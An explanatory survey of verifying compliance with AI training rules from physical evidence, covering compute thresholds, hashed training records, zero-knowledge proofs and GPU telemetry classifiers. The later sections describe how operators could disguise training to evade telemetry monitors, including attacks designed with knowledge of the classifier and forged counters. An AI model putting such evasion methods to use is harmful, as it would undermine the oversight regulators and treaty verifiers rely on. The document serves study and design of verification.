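# Verifying AI training from its physical effects, without access to model weights or data

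## What a verifier of AI training needs to know, and what it can do without

Verifying AI training means checking from outside whether an organisation that runs large numbers of AI chips (the operator) follows the rules about the models it trains. The party that checks, perhaps a regulator or a treaty body, is the verifier. A verifier could learn almost everything by reading the operator's code, data and finished models, but companies guard these as trade secrets and governments may guard them for security reasons. Some researchers have therefore turned to evidence that the chips produce simply by running, such as how much electricity they draw, how much heat they give off and how much of the time they are busy. How much a verifier can learn from this evidence depends on the rule being checked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) survey the options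 and warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of them.

### The training step

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. Large models need many GPUs working together. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, linked by fast connections and working on one model for weeks or months.

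Training changes the weights in small steps. Each step starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the network and compare its predictions with the right answers. The backward pass then works back through the network from the error and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Each chip has usually processed only part of the batch, so the chips exchange and combine their gradients. Finally, the optimiser update changes the weights. In the simplest version, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is its gradient and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number chosen by the developer. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times, with one batch per step.

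Inference is the use of a finished model. A chatbot processes the user's prompt in one short burst of heavy calculation and then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update, so the weights don't change.

Training and inference draw power differently. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that in a large training run, power is high while the chips calculate and drops while they exchange gradients, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. A server that answers many users has no such regular cycle, because requests join and leave the queue all the time. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens, because a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead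 Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical limit on any attempt to disguise training. The ratio is less useful to a verifier than it sounds, because a power meter does not count tokens and a busy inference server can use as much electricity as a slow training run.

### Counting operations, and the 10^26 line

Compute is measured by counting arithmetic operations. In a forward pass, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which count as two operations. The backward pass adds four more. Training a model with a trillion weights, all of them active, on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 10^26.

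The operation count depends on what one includes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion paper, separates the operations an algorithm requires from those the chips execute. The second number is larger whenever chips repeat a calculation, for instance to save memory, and the executed operations are the ones that use electricity. As a yardstick, the paper gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 89 million chip-hours, or about 10,000 years on one chip and three months on 40,000. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak, but newer chips are faster.

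The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.2, reproduced in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training of models above the threshold, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A new order revoked these requirements on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

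The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total (the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

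There are two reasons to count training compute and leave inference alone. First, large training runs need big sites, which are hard to hide, whereas anyone who holds a finished model can copy its weights without trace and, as Shavit points out, run it on consumer hardware. Second, training compute has been a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is available before anyone can test the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend its use as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

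Training compute is becoming a rougher guide to a model's capabilities. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, the first phase of training took 90–99% of the total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Since then, developers have relied more on other methods, including training models on synthetic data written by other models. Writing such data is inference, so a monitor that looks only for training would miss it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, and the company now favours a threshold of 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That change would make verification harder, because a run just over the lower threshold takes 9 million A100 chip-hours instead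 of 89 million and could fit into much smaller gaps in the monitoring.

### What kind of work, how much, and what went undeclared

A verifier may want to know what kind of work is running, how much of it ran, or whether anything ran that the operator did not declare. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A regular pattern in the power supply may show that a hall full of chips is training something without showing whether the run will end at 10^24 or 10^26 operations. Total electricity use helps estimate the amount of work but gives little evidence of its kind. Kimpson and colleagues address kind and amount in separate papers, with methods that have almost nothing in common.

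Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier could confirm that every declared job obeys the rules and still miss a violation in an undeclared one. The verifier must therefore also show that the declared jobs account for all the capacity of the known data centres, and that no unknown data centres exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual argument for known sites. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the chip-hours left unaccounted for must be too few for a violation.

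That argument is strong for a single known site. A site with 10,000 A100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the verifier can confirm 6.8 million of them, the remaining 400,000 are enough for about 4.5 × 10^23 operations at the chips' peak 16-bit rate. At that rate, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would take more than eighteen years. But about 220 sites with the same gap could together complete it in a month, so the verifier has to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours at every site that could take part. Physical sensors don't help with unknown sites, because a meter works only where someone has installed it. The possible ways to deal with those sites are control of the chip supply chain, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

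Different rules lean on these questions in different ways.

| Rule | Kind of work | Amount | Undeclared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site may run inference only | Decisive | Matters only if small training runs are exempt | Every chip on the site needs a monitor |
| Developers must register training above 10^26 operations | Needed, since inference does not count | Decisive, over the whole run and all sites | Needed, since an operator could leave out a run or part of one |
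| A site may not exceed a total amount of computation | Not needed | Decisive | Needed |
| A model must pass a safety test or avoid certain training data | Not enough: the verifier needs evidence about the model or data | Not needed | Needed, since an operator could present one model and train another |

The last row requires more than physical evidence, because no reading of power or heat will show whether a model passed a test. Physical evidence can still help by making it harder to run a second, unregistered project on the same chips.

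### What "content-agnostic" promises

Rahman and Tajdari use the term content-agnostic for signals that show the "physical effects of computation without accessing model weights, training data, or hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or batch size. The signals they use are a GPU's reports about itself, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. They also say that the monitor does not access the program's logic.

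The word "accessing" limits the definition to what goes into the instrument. A skilled analyst could still infer things from the readings that the instrument never accessed. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of training varies with model size and batch size, so a meter that records the rhythm also records a little information about both.

Writers on verification also use words like "confidential" and "privacy-preserving" for very different arrangements. With a power meter, the signal is supposed to contain neither the weights nor the training data. The verifier has no copy of the weights for anyone to steal, so the remaining risk is that someone could infer confidential information from the readings.

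Shavit's proposal instead records the content of training but hides it from the verifier. Chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, the operator stores a full transcript of the training, and the verifier receives only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to a file's contents without revealing them. To test a transcript, someone must rerun part of the training on machines that both sides trust. Unlike a power meter, the scheme can support rules about data and test results. Its secrecy depends on the security of the stored files and the trusted machines, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

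The operator can also show the content to an inspector it trusts. AI companies already do this voluntarily. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluation group, study confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact the published version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An inspector with that kind of access can learn far more than any sensor could reveal, but everyone else has to take the inspector's word. That may be enough when a company has invited the evaluator in, but it is much harder to imagine between rival states.

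### Two kinds of operator

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two parties that might want to hide training. One is a cloud customer, who rents GPUs by the hour. The customer controls the programs that run on them, but the cloud company controls the hardware, the underlying operating system and the software that divides each machine among customers. The company can therefore collect readings from its own chips and has good reason to believe them. Executive Order 14110 relied on this when it directed the Commerce Secretary to draft rules under which American cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers. However, a customer can split a run among several companies so that none of them sees a reportable amount. Catching that depends on each company recognising training on its own machines.

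The other kind of operator owns the hardware, controls all the software and has physical access to the racks. If the chip's readings pass through the owner's software, the owner can replace them with false ones or replay readings recorded during permitted work. The verifier then needs either a tamper-resistant read path, which gets readings off the chip without letting the owner forge them, or its own sensor outside the chip. The companies that train the largest models and governments that run their own data centres fall into this group whenever they own the chips, so results from the easier cloud setting apply to them only if the readings are genuine.

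### Detection rates and false alarms

Monitors of this sort can't give certain answers. Their performance is measured by the detection rate, which is the share of training they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work they flag.

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 permitted jobs and 10 hidden training jobs. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, it flags 9 of the hidden jobs and 30 of the permitted ones, so more than three quarters of its 39 alarms are false. A stricter setting might lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%. The monitor would then raise 8 alarms, 7 of them correct, and miss 3 training jobs. Papers often report overall accuracy first, but it hides this trade-off, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of these jobs.

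Which setting is better depends on who has to deal with the mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms in order to miss less, while a cloud company would rather not accuse its customers. The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on how often the test is run. Kimpson and colleagues report detection in five-minute observations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 of those, so a site doing only permitted work would set off about three false alarms a day if the verifier acted on each observation separately. But a training run that lasts for weeks would have to escape detection in thousands of observations.

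## Hashed training records: the 2023 proposal to verify without disclosure

Enforcing rules about training data or test results takes more than physical evidence. In March 2023, Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, proposed hashed training records meant to let a verifier enforce such rules while keeping the content of training secret. Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design with several unsolved parts, and most later work on confidential verification tries to solve one of them.

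### Snapshots on the chip

The design relies on a chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operator's programs. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the model weights from its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy would hold only a piece of it, called a shard. The operator would keep the copy. The firmware would compute a hash of it and either store the hash in on-chip memory that only firmware can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts.

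Nobody can feasibly recover the shard from its hash or find another file with the same hash, so if the verifier later asks for the shard, only the original will match.

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Training arrives at those values, apart from some rounding noise, only with a particular starting point, settings, data and data order. Shavit argues that an operator would probably find it very hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same shard. A single snapshot is therefore useful as evidence about a whole run.

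### How many chips to inspect

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, so Shavit proposes inspections as well as logs. Inspectors would pick chips at random from an ownership register, confirm their serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. They would need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run.

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the successor to the A100, and secretly carries out a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Shavit credits each chip with 10^15 operations a second, so the run takes 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips for a year. A chip picked at random has a 4.03% chance of being one of them. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a chance of 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, of having logged at least one within 30 days. Each inspection therefore has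 a 3.83% chance of finding evidence. To have a 90% chance of catching the run, the verifier needs *n* inspections, where

*n* = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.0383) ≈ 59.

Spread over the year, that comes to about five chips a month. Smaller runs use fewer chips and take more inspections to find, as Shavit's figures for an operator with 100,000 H100s show:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection |
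|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would therefore require roughly ten times as many inspections. Shavit also estimates that finding a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as the H100. That would require about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

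The 90% guarantee covers only runs that continue to at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks just like one from a permitted run that stopped there, so the calculation counts only snapshots from after the run crosses the threshold. To catch runs at the threshold itself, a verifier can put half the threshold into the formula, which requires about twice as many inspections.

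### Re-running part of the record

For every snapshot that the inspectors find, the operator must produce a matching training transcript. The transcript contains the code and hyperparameters, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular points in the run. At first the operator hands over only hashes of these files. The verifier then chooses which segments of the transcript to test.

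The test takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The operator supplies the files, and the cluster hashes them to confirm they are the ones the operator reported. It then loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* training steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they carry out the same calculation, so the transcript passes if the distance between the result and the checkpoint is below a small tolerance, ε. If the chip's own snapshot falls within those *k* steps, the re-run weights must match it too.

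In principle, only the verdict leaves the cluster. But Shavit concedes that the operator may also have to reveal how much the weights changed between checkpoints, so the verifier can decide which segments look suspicious.

Once a transcript has passed, the cluster can run other programs on it to check things that would not show up in a power reading. It can search a random sample of the data for code that exploits security flaws, calculate what share of the steps used reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts), or measure the finished model's score on a dangerous-capability test. A rule can combine these checks, for example by capping the test score only for models that had more than a certain amount of one type of training.

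### What the scheme demands

The transcript test is the proposal's weakest point. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier can check only a few segments. Shavit borrows the method from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme that lets developers show that a model is their own work. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that scheme, and a treaty verifier faces a harder problem because the operator knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run. Shavit specifies that an adequate test would have to accept honest transcripts, cost little and make forgery prohibitively expensive, but leaves finding one to others.

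Some precautions would help. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. But an operator can't commit in advance to the data for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of it during training. This kind of training has grown a lot since 2023.

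The proposal also adds overhead. Chips pause for snapshots, each checkpoint can take terabytes of storage, and the trusted cluster has to repeat some of the training. Shavit doesn't give a total overhead but remarks that operators would accept 1% much more easily than 20%. Operators also have to keep transcripts of their small runs, since an unexplained shard could come from a run of any size. Chipmakers would have to build the logging into their products, and hundreds of thousands of chips already in use in 2023 might never get it.

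Data-centre GPUs also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network and should therefore be logging weights. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the scheme can only show that no forbidden run took place on the others.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed forged transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method relies on the fact that just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. The verifier can measure the advantage at each checkpoint by subtracting the model's error on the declared passages from its error on held-out text. If the transcript is genuine, the difference should peak at the checkpoint right after the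 model trained on those passages.

The new tests take only forward passes, so the verifier can test every segment and save the more compute-intensive re-runs for suspicious ones. On a 1% sample of the data, the tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The protocol also derives the starting weights and data order from a hash of the dataset. If an operator later changes a single character in the dataset, the prescribed order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

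Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion weights. In the GPT-2 experiments, they could tell honest segments from ones where the operator had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Undeclared data was harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for passages it doesn't have. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more data from a collection of computer code, the weights moved suspiciously far. Smaller additions can escape notice, which seriously limits the tests' use in enforcing a rule against dangerous data, because an operator breaking that rule would want to hide an addition.

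The paper also drops the privacy requirement. It assumes that the verifier may see the data, weights and code and will keep them safe, and leaves confidentiality to future work. Its only suggestion for confidentiality is Shavit's earlier one, to disclose hashes and bring the files to a secure cluster.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. It could replace the trusted cluster, but Shavit judged it far too slow for large models. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite a later estimate by Baker and colleagues that put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. They attribute this overhead to earlier systems converting the model's arithmetic into a form that suits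 cryptography and then proving the whole calculation. Their own design checks random samples of the arithmetic that the GPUs actually did.

Before training, the operator publishes a single hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It builds this hash from Merkle trees, in which a computer hashes the pieces of a file, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until one is left. The operator can later prove that a piece belongs to the tree without showing the rest. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the operator publishes the hashes in a chain. Meanwhile, the verifier's own devices on the cables between servers hash the traffic. Without these taps, all the evidence would come from the operator, who could publish a consistent record of a run that never happened.

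Before training, the verifier randomly chooses which steps to check and commits to that choice with a hash, so neither side can adapt to the other. It reveals the choice once the record is complete. The operator then re-runs those steps on its own chips and feeds the intermediate results into a public checking program. This program runs in a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", software that produces a proof that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program checks that the results match the published hashes and recalculates a random sample of the entries. If an error affects 1% of the entries, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses it is 0.99^4605, or about 10^(−20). The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights.

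The protocol begins with a "genesis proof", which shows that the first training step started from the committed weights, data and code. Proofs of sampled steps follow during or after the run. The operator can also promise limits in advance, and each step proof must then show that the run stays within them. For a compute limit, the proof includes a running total, *F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + the operations in step *t*, which must stay below the declared maximum. Other promises could rule out a reinforcement learning phase or cap the share of the dataset that a public filter flags as dangerous.

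The figure of 10^(−20) applies only to steps that the verifier samples. If 1% of all steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, the chance that it misses all the false ones is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of that size has just a 1% chance of including it. This hardly matters for a compute limit, because one step is a tiny part of the total, but rules about data would need denser sampling. The proposal also makes public the number of layers, the number of steps and the training schedule, and a developer might well object to publishing some of that.

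Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the operator's overhead would be 2–10% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the overhead comes from making the GPUs add numbers in the same order every time, so that a re-run gives an identical result. They measured this on a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, where it slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the text sequences. A training step of the larger model takes about a second, but proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The verifier would therefore request proofs of few complete steps and many small checks, at an estimated total cost of $326,000.

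Very little of this exists yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, for a language model with even a million weights. This is one of thirteen open problems the authors list, and the protocol would need to be redesigned if it turns out to be impossible. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Frontier developers increasingly rely on all three. The authors expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a grant application by one of them, is more cautious. It describes the most likely failure as finding no protocol that is both secure and affordable.

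Other groups have made the problem easier by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of weights, and proves that the operator used permitted data and didn't skip any updates. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished model predicts a set of test passages. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations it covers takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. But a verifier can't use a proof about the finished model to determine how much computation went into it, as a compute threshold requires.

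### The case for cruder evidence

Near-term verification plans still depend on a trusted place to run the checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says rules on data centres could be verified within a few years with a serious effort, but one such scheme needs new verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also favours examining the evidence on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

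A sensor on a power cable avoids most of these demands. It works on chips already in use, without new firmware, and the operator doesn't have to store transcripts or bring its weights to a machine that a rival helped to build. However, the verifier cannot use it to check data or hyperparameters. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a meeting on AI verification in May 2026, argues in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that the coarseness of such sensors can be an advantage between states, where fear of leaks is greatest. It adds that a hostile state would probably find outside measurements harder to manipulate than reports from trusted hardware inside a data centre it controls.

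Physical signals might also help determine whether a chip is training a neural network at all, a problem that forced Shavit to exempt some chips. Shavit had asked for "cheaper, lower-fidelity alternatives" to re-running training. These would establish only a few facts about a run, and more thorough checks would follow if something looked wrong.

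## Reading the chip's own power and utilisation counters

GPUs measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use so that data-centre staff can prevent overheating and find faulty chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can recognise AI training from such readings with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Virginia, published such a test that June.

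### The experiment

The readings come through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), software that works with every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of its counters: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data the GPU sends and receives over its link to the rest of the server. They took one reading a second, which doesn't measurably slow the GPU. More detailed monitoring can slow the work much more. WAVE, which identifies types of inference from a GPU's internal performance counters, makes it take 13 to 54 times as long.

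The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Training accounted for 867 runs, from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and 421 of these were disguised as something else. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five GPU-minutes each.

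They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each one. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified the windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the GPU is training. A verifier can change the probability that triggers an alarm without retraining the classifier.

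The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not been trained on. It flagged 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The windows come from 1,396 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones, although Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without disguises. For undisguised work alone, accuracy was 100% when the classifier had examples from every GPU model, and averaged 97.6% when the researchers withheld every run of the workload they were testing. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed accuracy, which was still 98.15%.

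The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate because the tests did not include inference servers with many simultaneous users. Serving many users at once is the normal workload at an AI company's inference site, so it is most of what a monitor there would measure.

### What the classifier measures

Most of the features are simple. Thirteen statistics, such as the average, range and variability, summarise each of the nine signals, which gives 117 features. Another fifteen measure how closely power, memory use and processor use resemble their own values one, two, five, ten and twenty seconds earlier. Others capture regular cycles in the power draw, the growth of memory use, and how often the GPU goes idle. Combinations of features matter a lot. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data.

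One reading a second is too slow to capture the one-second power cycle of a large training run, because capturing a cycle requires at least two readings. The classifier must therefore depend mainly on slower patterns. One of its features is meant to detect a cycle that repeats with each full pass through the dataset. A pass can take less than a minute in a small experiment but takes weeks or months for a frontier model, so this feature would probably be useless for the runs regulators care about most.

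The version Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use has two stages. The first separates AI from other work, such as simulations, using all the features. The second separates training from inference using only the shape and timing of the signals, not the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. This helps it work on unfamiliar chips, because 400 watts may be close to the limit for one GPU and moderate for another, while a repeating pattern means much the same on both.

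To test this, the researchers withheld each of nine GPU models in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight and tried it on the one withheld. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the B200. The training data had to be varied, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. The test is easier than it sounds because it withheld a chip but not the programs that ran on it, so the classifier could have been trained on the same programs running on other GPUs. Some of the chips are also closely related, such as two versions of the A100. The results show that a regulator need not start again with each new Nvidia chip, but chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon remain untested.

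A smaller study from 2026, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, deals with unfamiliar models instead of unfamiliar chips. Its verifier learned only from power readings taken while a GPU trained Meta's Llama models, then measured how far new readings were from the Llama readings. Readings from training Qwen, Alibaba's model family, were close to them, while readings from inference were further away. This approach is attractive because the verifier doesn't need examples of everything else a GPU might do.

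But training ResNet-50, an image classifier, also came out far from the Llama runs, and BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The verifier had therefore learned only what training a Llama-like model looks like. That may be enough for a rule about large language models, as long as developers keep training them in roughly the same way. The experiments used a single GPU, so they don't show whether the pattern is the same in a cluster.

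### Does the energy cost give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also argue from physics that because training needs roughly three times as much computation per token as inference, an operator can spread the energy use over time or train less, but can't train on a given number of tokens with only the energy that inference would need. They expect energy-based features to become more important as operators learn to defeat other features.

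The difficulty is that the counters record watts, not tokens. A GPU's power draw above its idle level is roughly

*P* = *e* × *r*,

where *e* is the energy per token and *r* is the number of tokens per second. Suppose inference takes 1 joule per token and training takes 3. A GPU that trains on 200 tokens a second draws 600 watts, and so does one that runs inference on 600 tokens a second. Only someone who knows *r* can tell them apart by energy alone.

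The threefold ratio is also a ratio of operations, and energy use isn't exactly proportional to operations. When a language model generates an answer one token at a time, the GPU spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, which also takes energy. The energy ratio per token could therefore be well below three.

Two of the researchers' results suggest that power levels contribute little to identifying training. The second stage of their classifier, which separates training from inference, does not use average power. In a separate experiment on an H100, they measured the arithmetic intensity (operations performed per byte moved from memory) of 286 set-ups that involved no training. In 101 of them, or 35%, the intensity fell within the range they had found for training. They concluded that a monitor has to look at how the signals change over time.

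In measurements from Microsoft's data centres, inference used less power than training. This is useful evidence about how companies normally run their chips, but the difference is not a physical limit, because training more slowly also uses less power.

The energy argument would be much stronger if the verifier had a reliable count of tokens. If a site used three times as much electricity as its declared inference could explain, the operator would have to account for the rest. But a count supplied by the operator would itself need checking, and the nine counters can't be used for that.

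### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier withstands deception by trying to fool it themselves. In each of five rounds, they designed new ways to make training look like permitted work, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, and then retrained it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught 100% of each family once it had trained on it, but that is the least informative result, since a real operator would not supply examples in advance. The researchers therefore also withheld each family in turn, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the missing one.

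| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection when trained only on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to how hard the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use, or imitation of other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguises spread across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
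| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Average detection of a withheld disguise was 95.2% across the families in the first four rounds. Including the fifth round lowered the average to 92.2%, and detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families. These figures cover only disguised training, so they don't show whether a classifier trained to detect more disguises also raises more false alarms about honest inference.

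The multi-GPU result is the most encouraging for a verifier, because frontier models are trained on many GPUs. GPUs training a model together must keep exchanging data, and Rahman and Tajdari say that their classifier learned to recognise this traffic. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, the fast connection that carries most of the traffic, so the classifier must detect the traffic's indirect effects on other readings. But the tests covered only four families of multi-GPU disguise, on single servers with up to eight GPUs. A large run uses thousands of servers, connected by other kinds of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, which is plausible but untested.

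Public research clusters could supply the missing data. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they publish counter readings from known training runs. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss system with more than 10,000 GPUs that researchers used to train the open model Apertus. Such data would help test whether the classifier works at scale, but would reveal little about how well it handles disguised workloads, because these clusters would have no reason to disguise theirs.

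In the fifth round, the researchers let the attacker study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected withheld disguises 87% of the time when the operator fine-tuned a whole model, and 43% of the time when the operator used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of weights and so leaves a fainter trace. Nobody would train a frontier model from scratch with LoRA, so the lower rate matters more for a rule that allows a site to run only inference than for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

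Rahman and Tajdari call this round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Another LessWrong post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, objects that this would be normal under a treaty. Rival states would want to inspect any program that might be used to accuse them of cheating, so both sides would have a copy. The post suggests making the method public and keeping only the timing and choice of measurements secret. That would help against an operator who behaves well only when it expects a check, but less against a disguise that runs all the time.

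The objection is convincing for treaties. An operator with a copy could try out disguises in private until one worked. The verifier would learn of a new disguise only by catching it or inventing it first. A long run gives the verifier many chances to catch a disguise, but they are not independent, because a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next.

Disguising a training run makes it more expensive. In the most extreme tests, the GPU was idle 95% of the time. At that pace, a run that would normally occupy 4,030 H100s for a year would need about 80,000. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such costs make disguise uneconomic for frontier models. Their argument is persuasive if the cover is idle time or pointless computation, but if a company hides its training among inference for paying customers, the revenue offsets much of the cost of the cover. A government that wants a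 model badly enough may also accept the expense.

### Keeping the readings honest

All of these results assume that the readings are true. But NVML runs on the server, not on the GPU, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that an operator with full control of the server can forge the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a current probe that the verifier owns.

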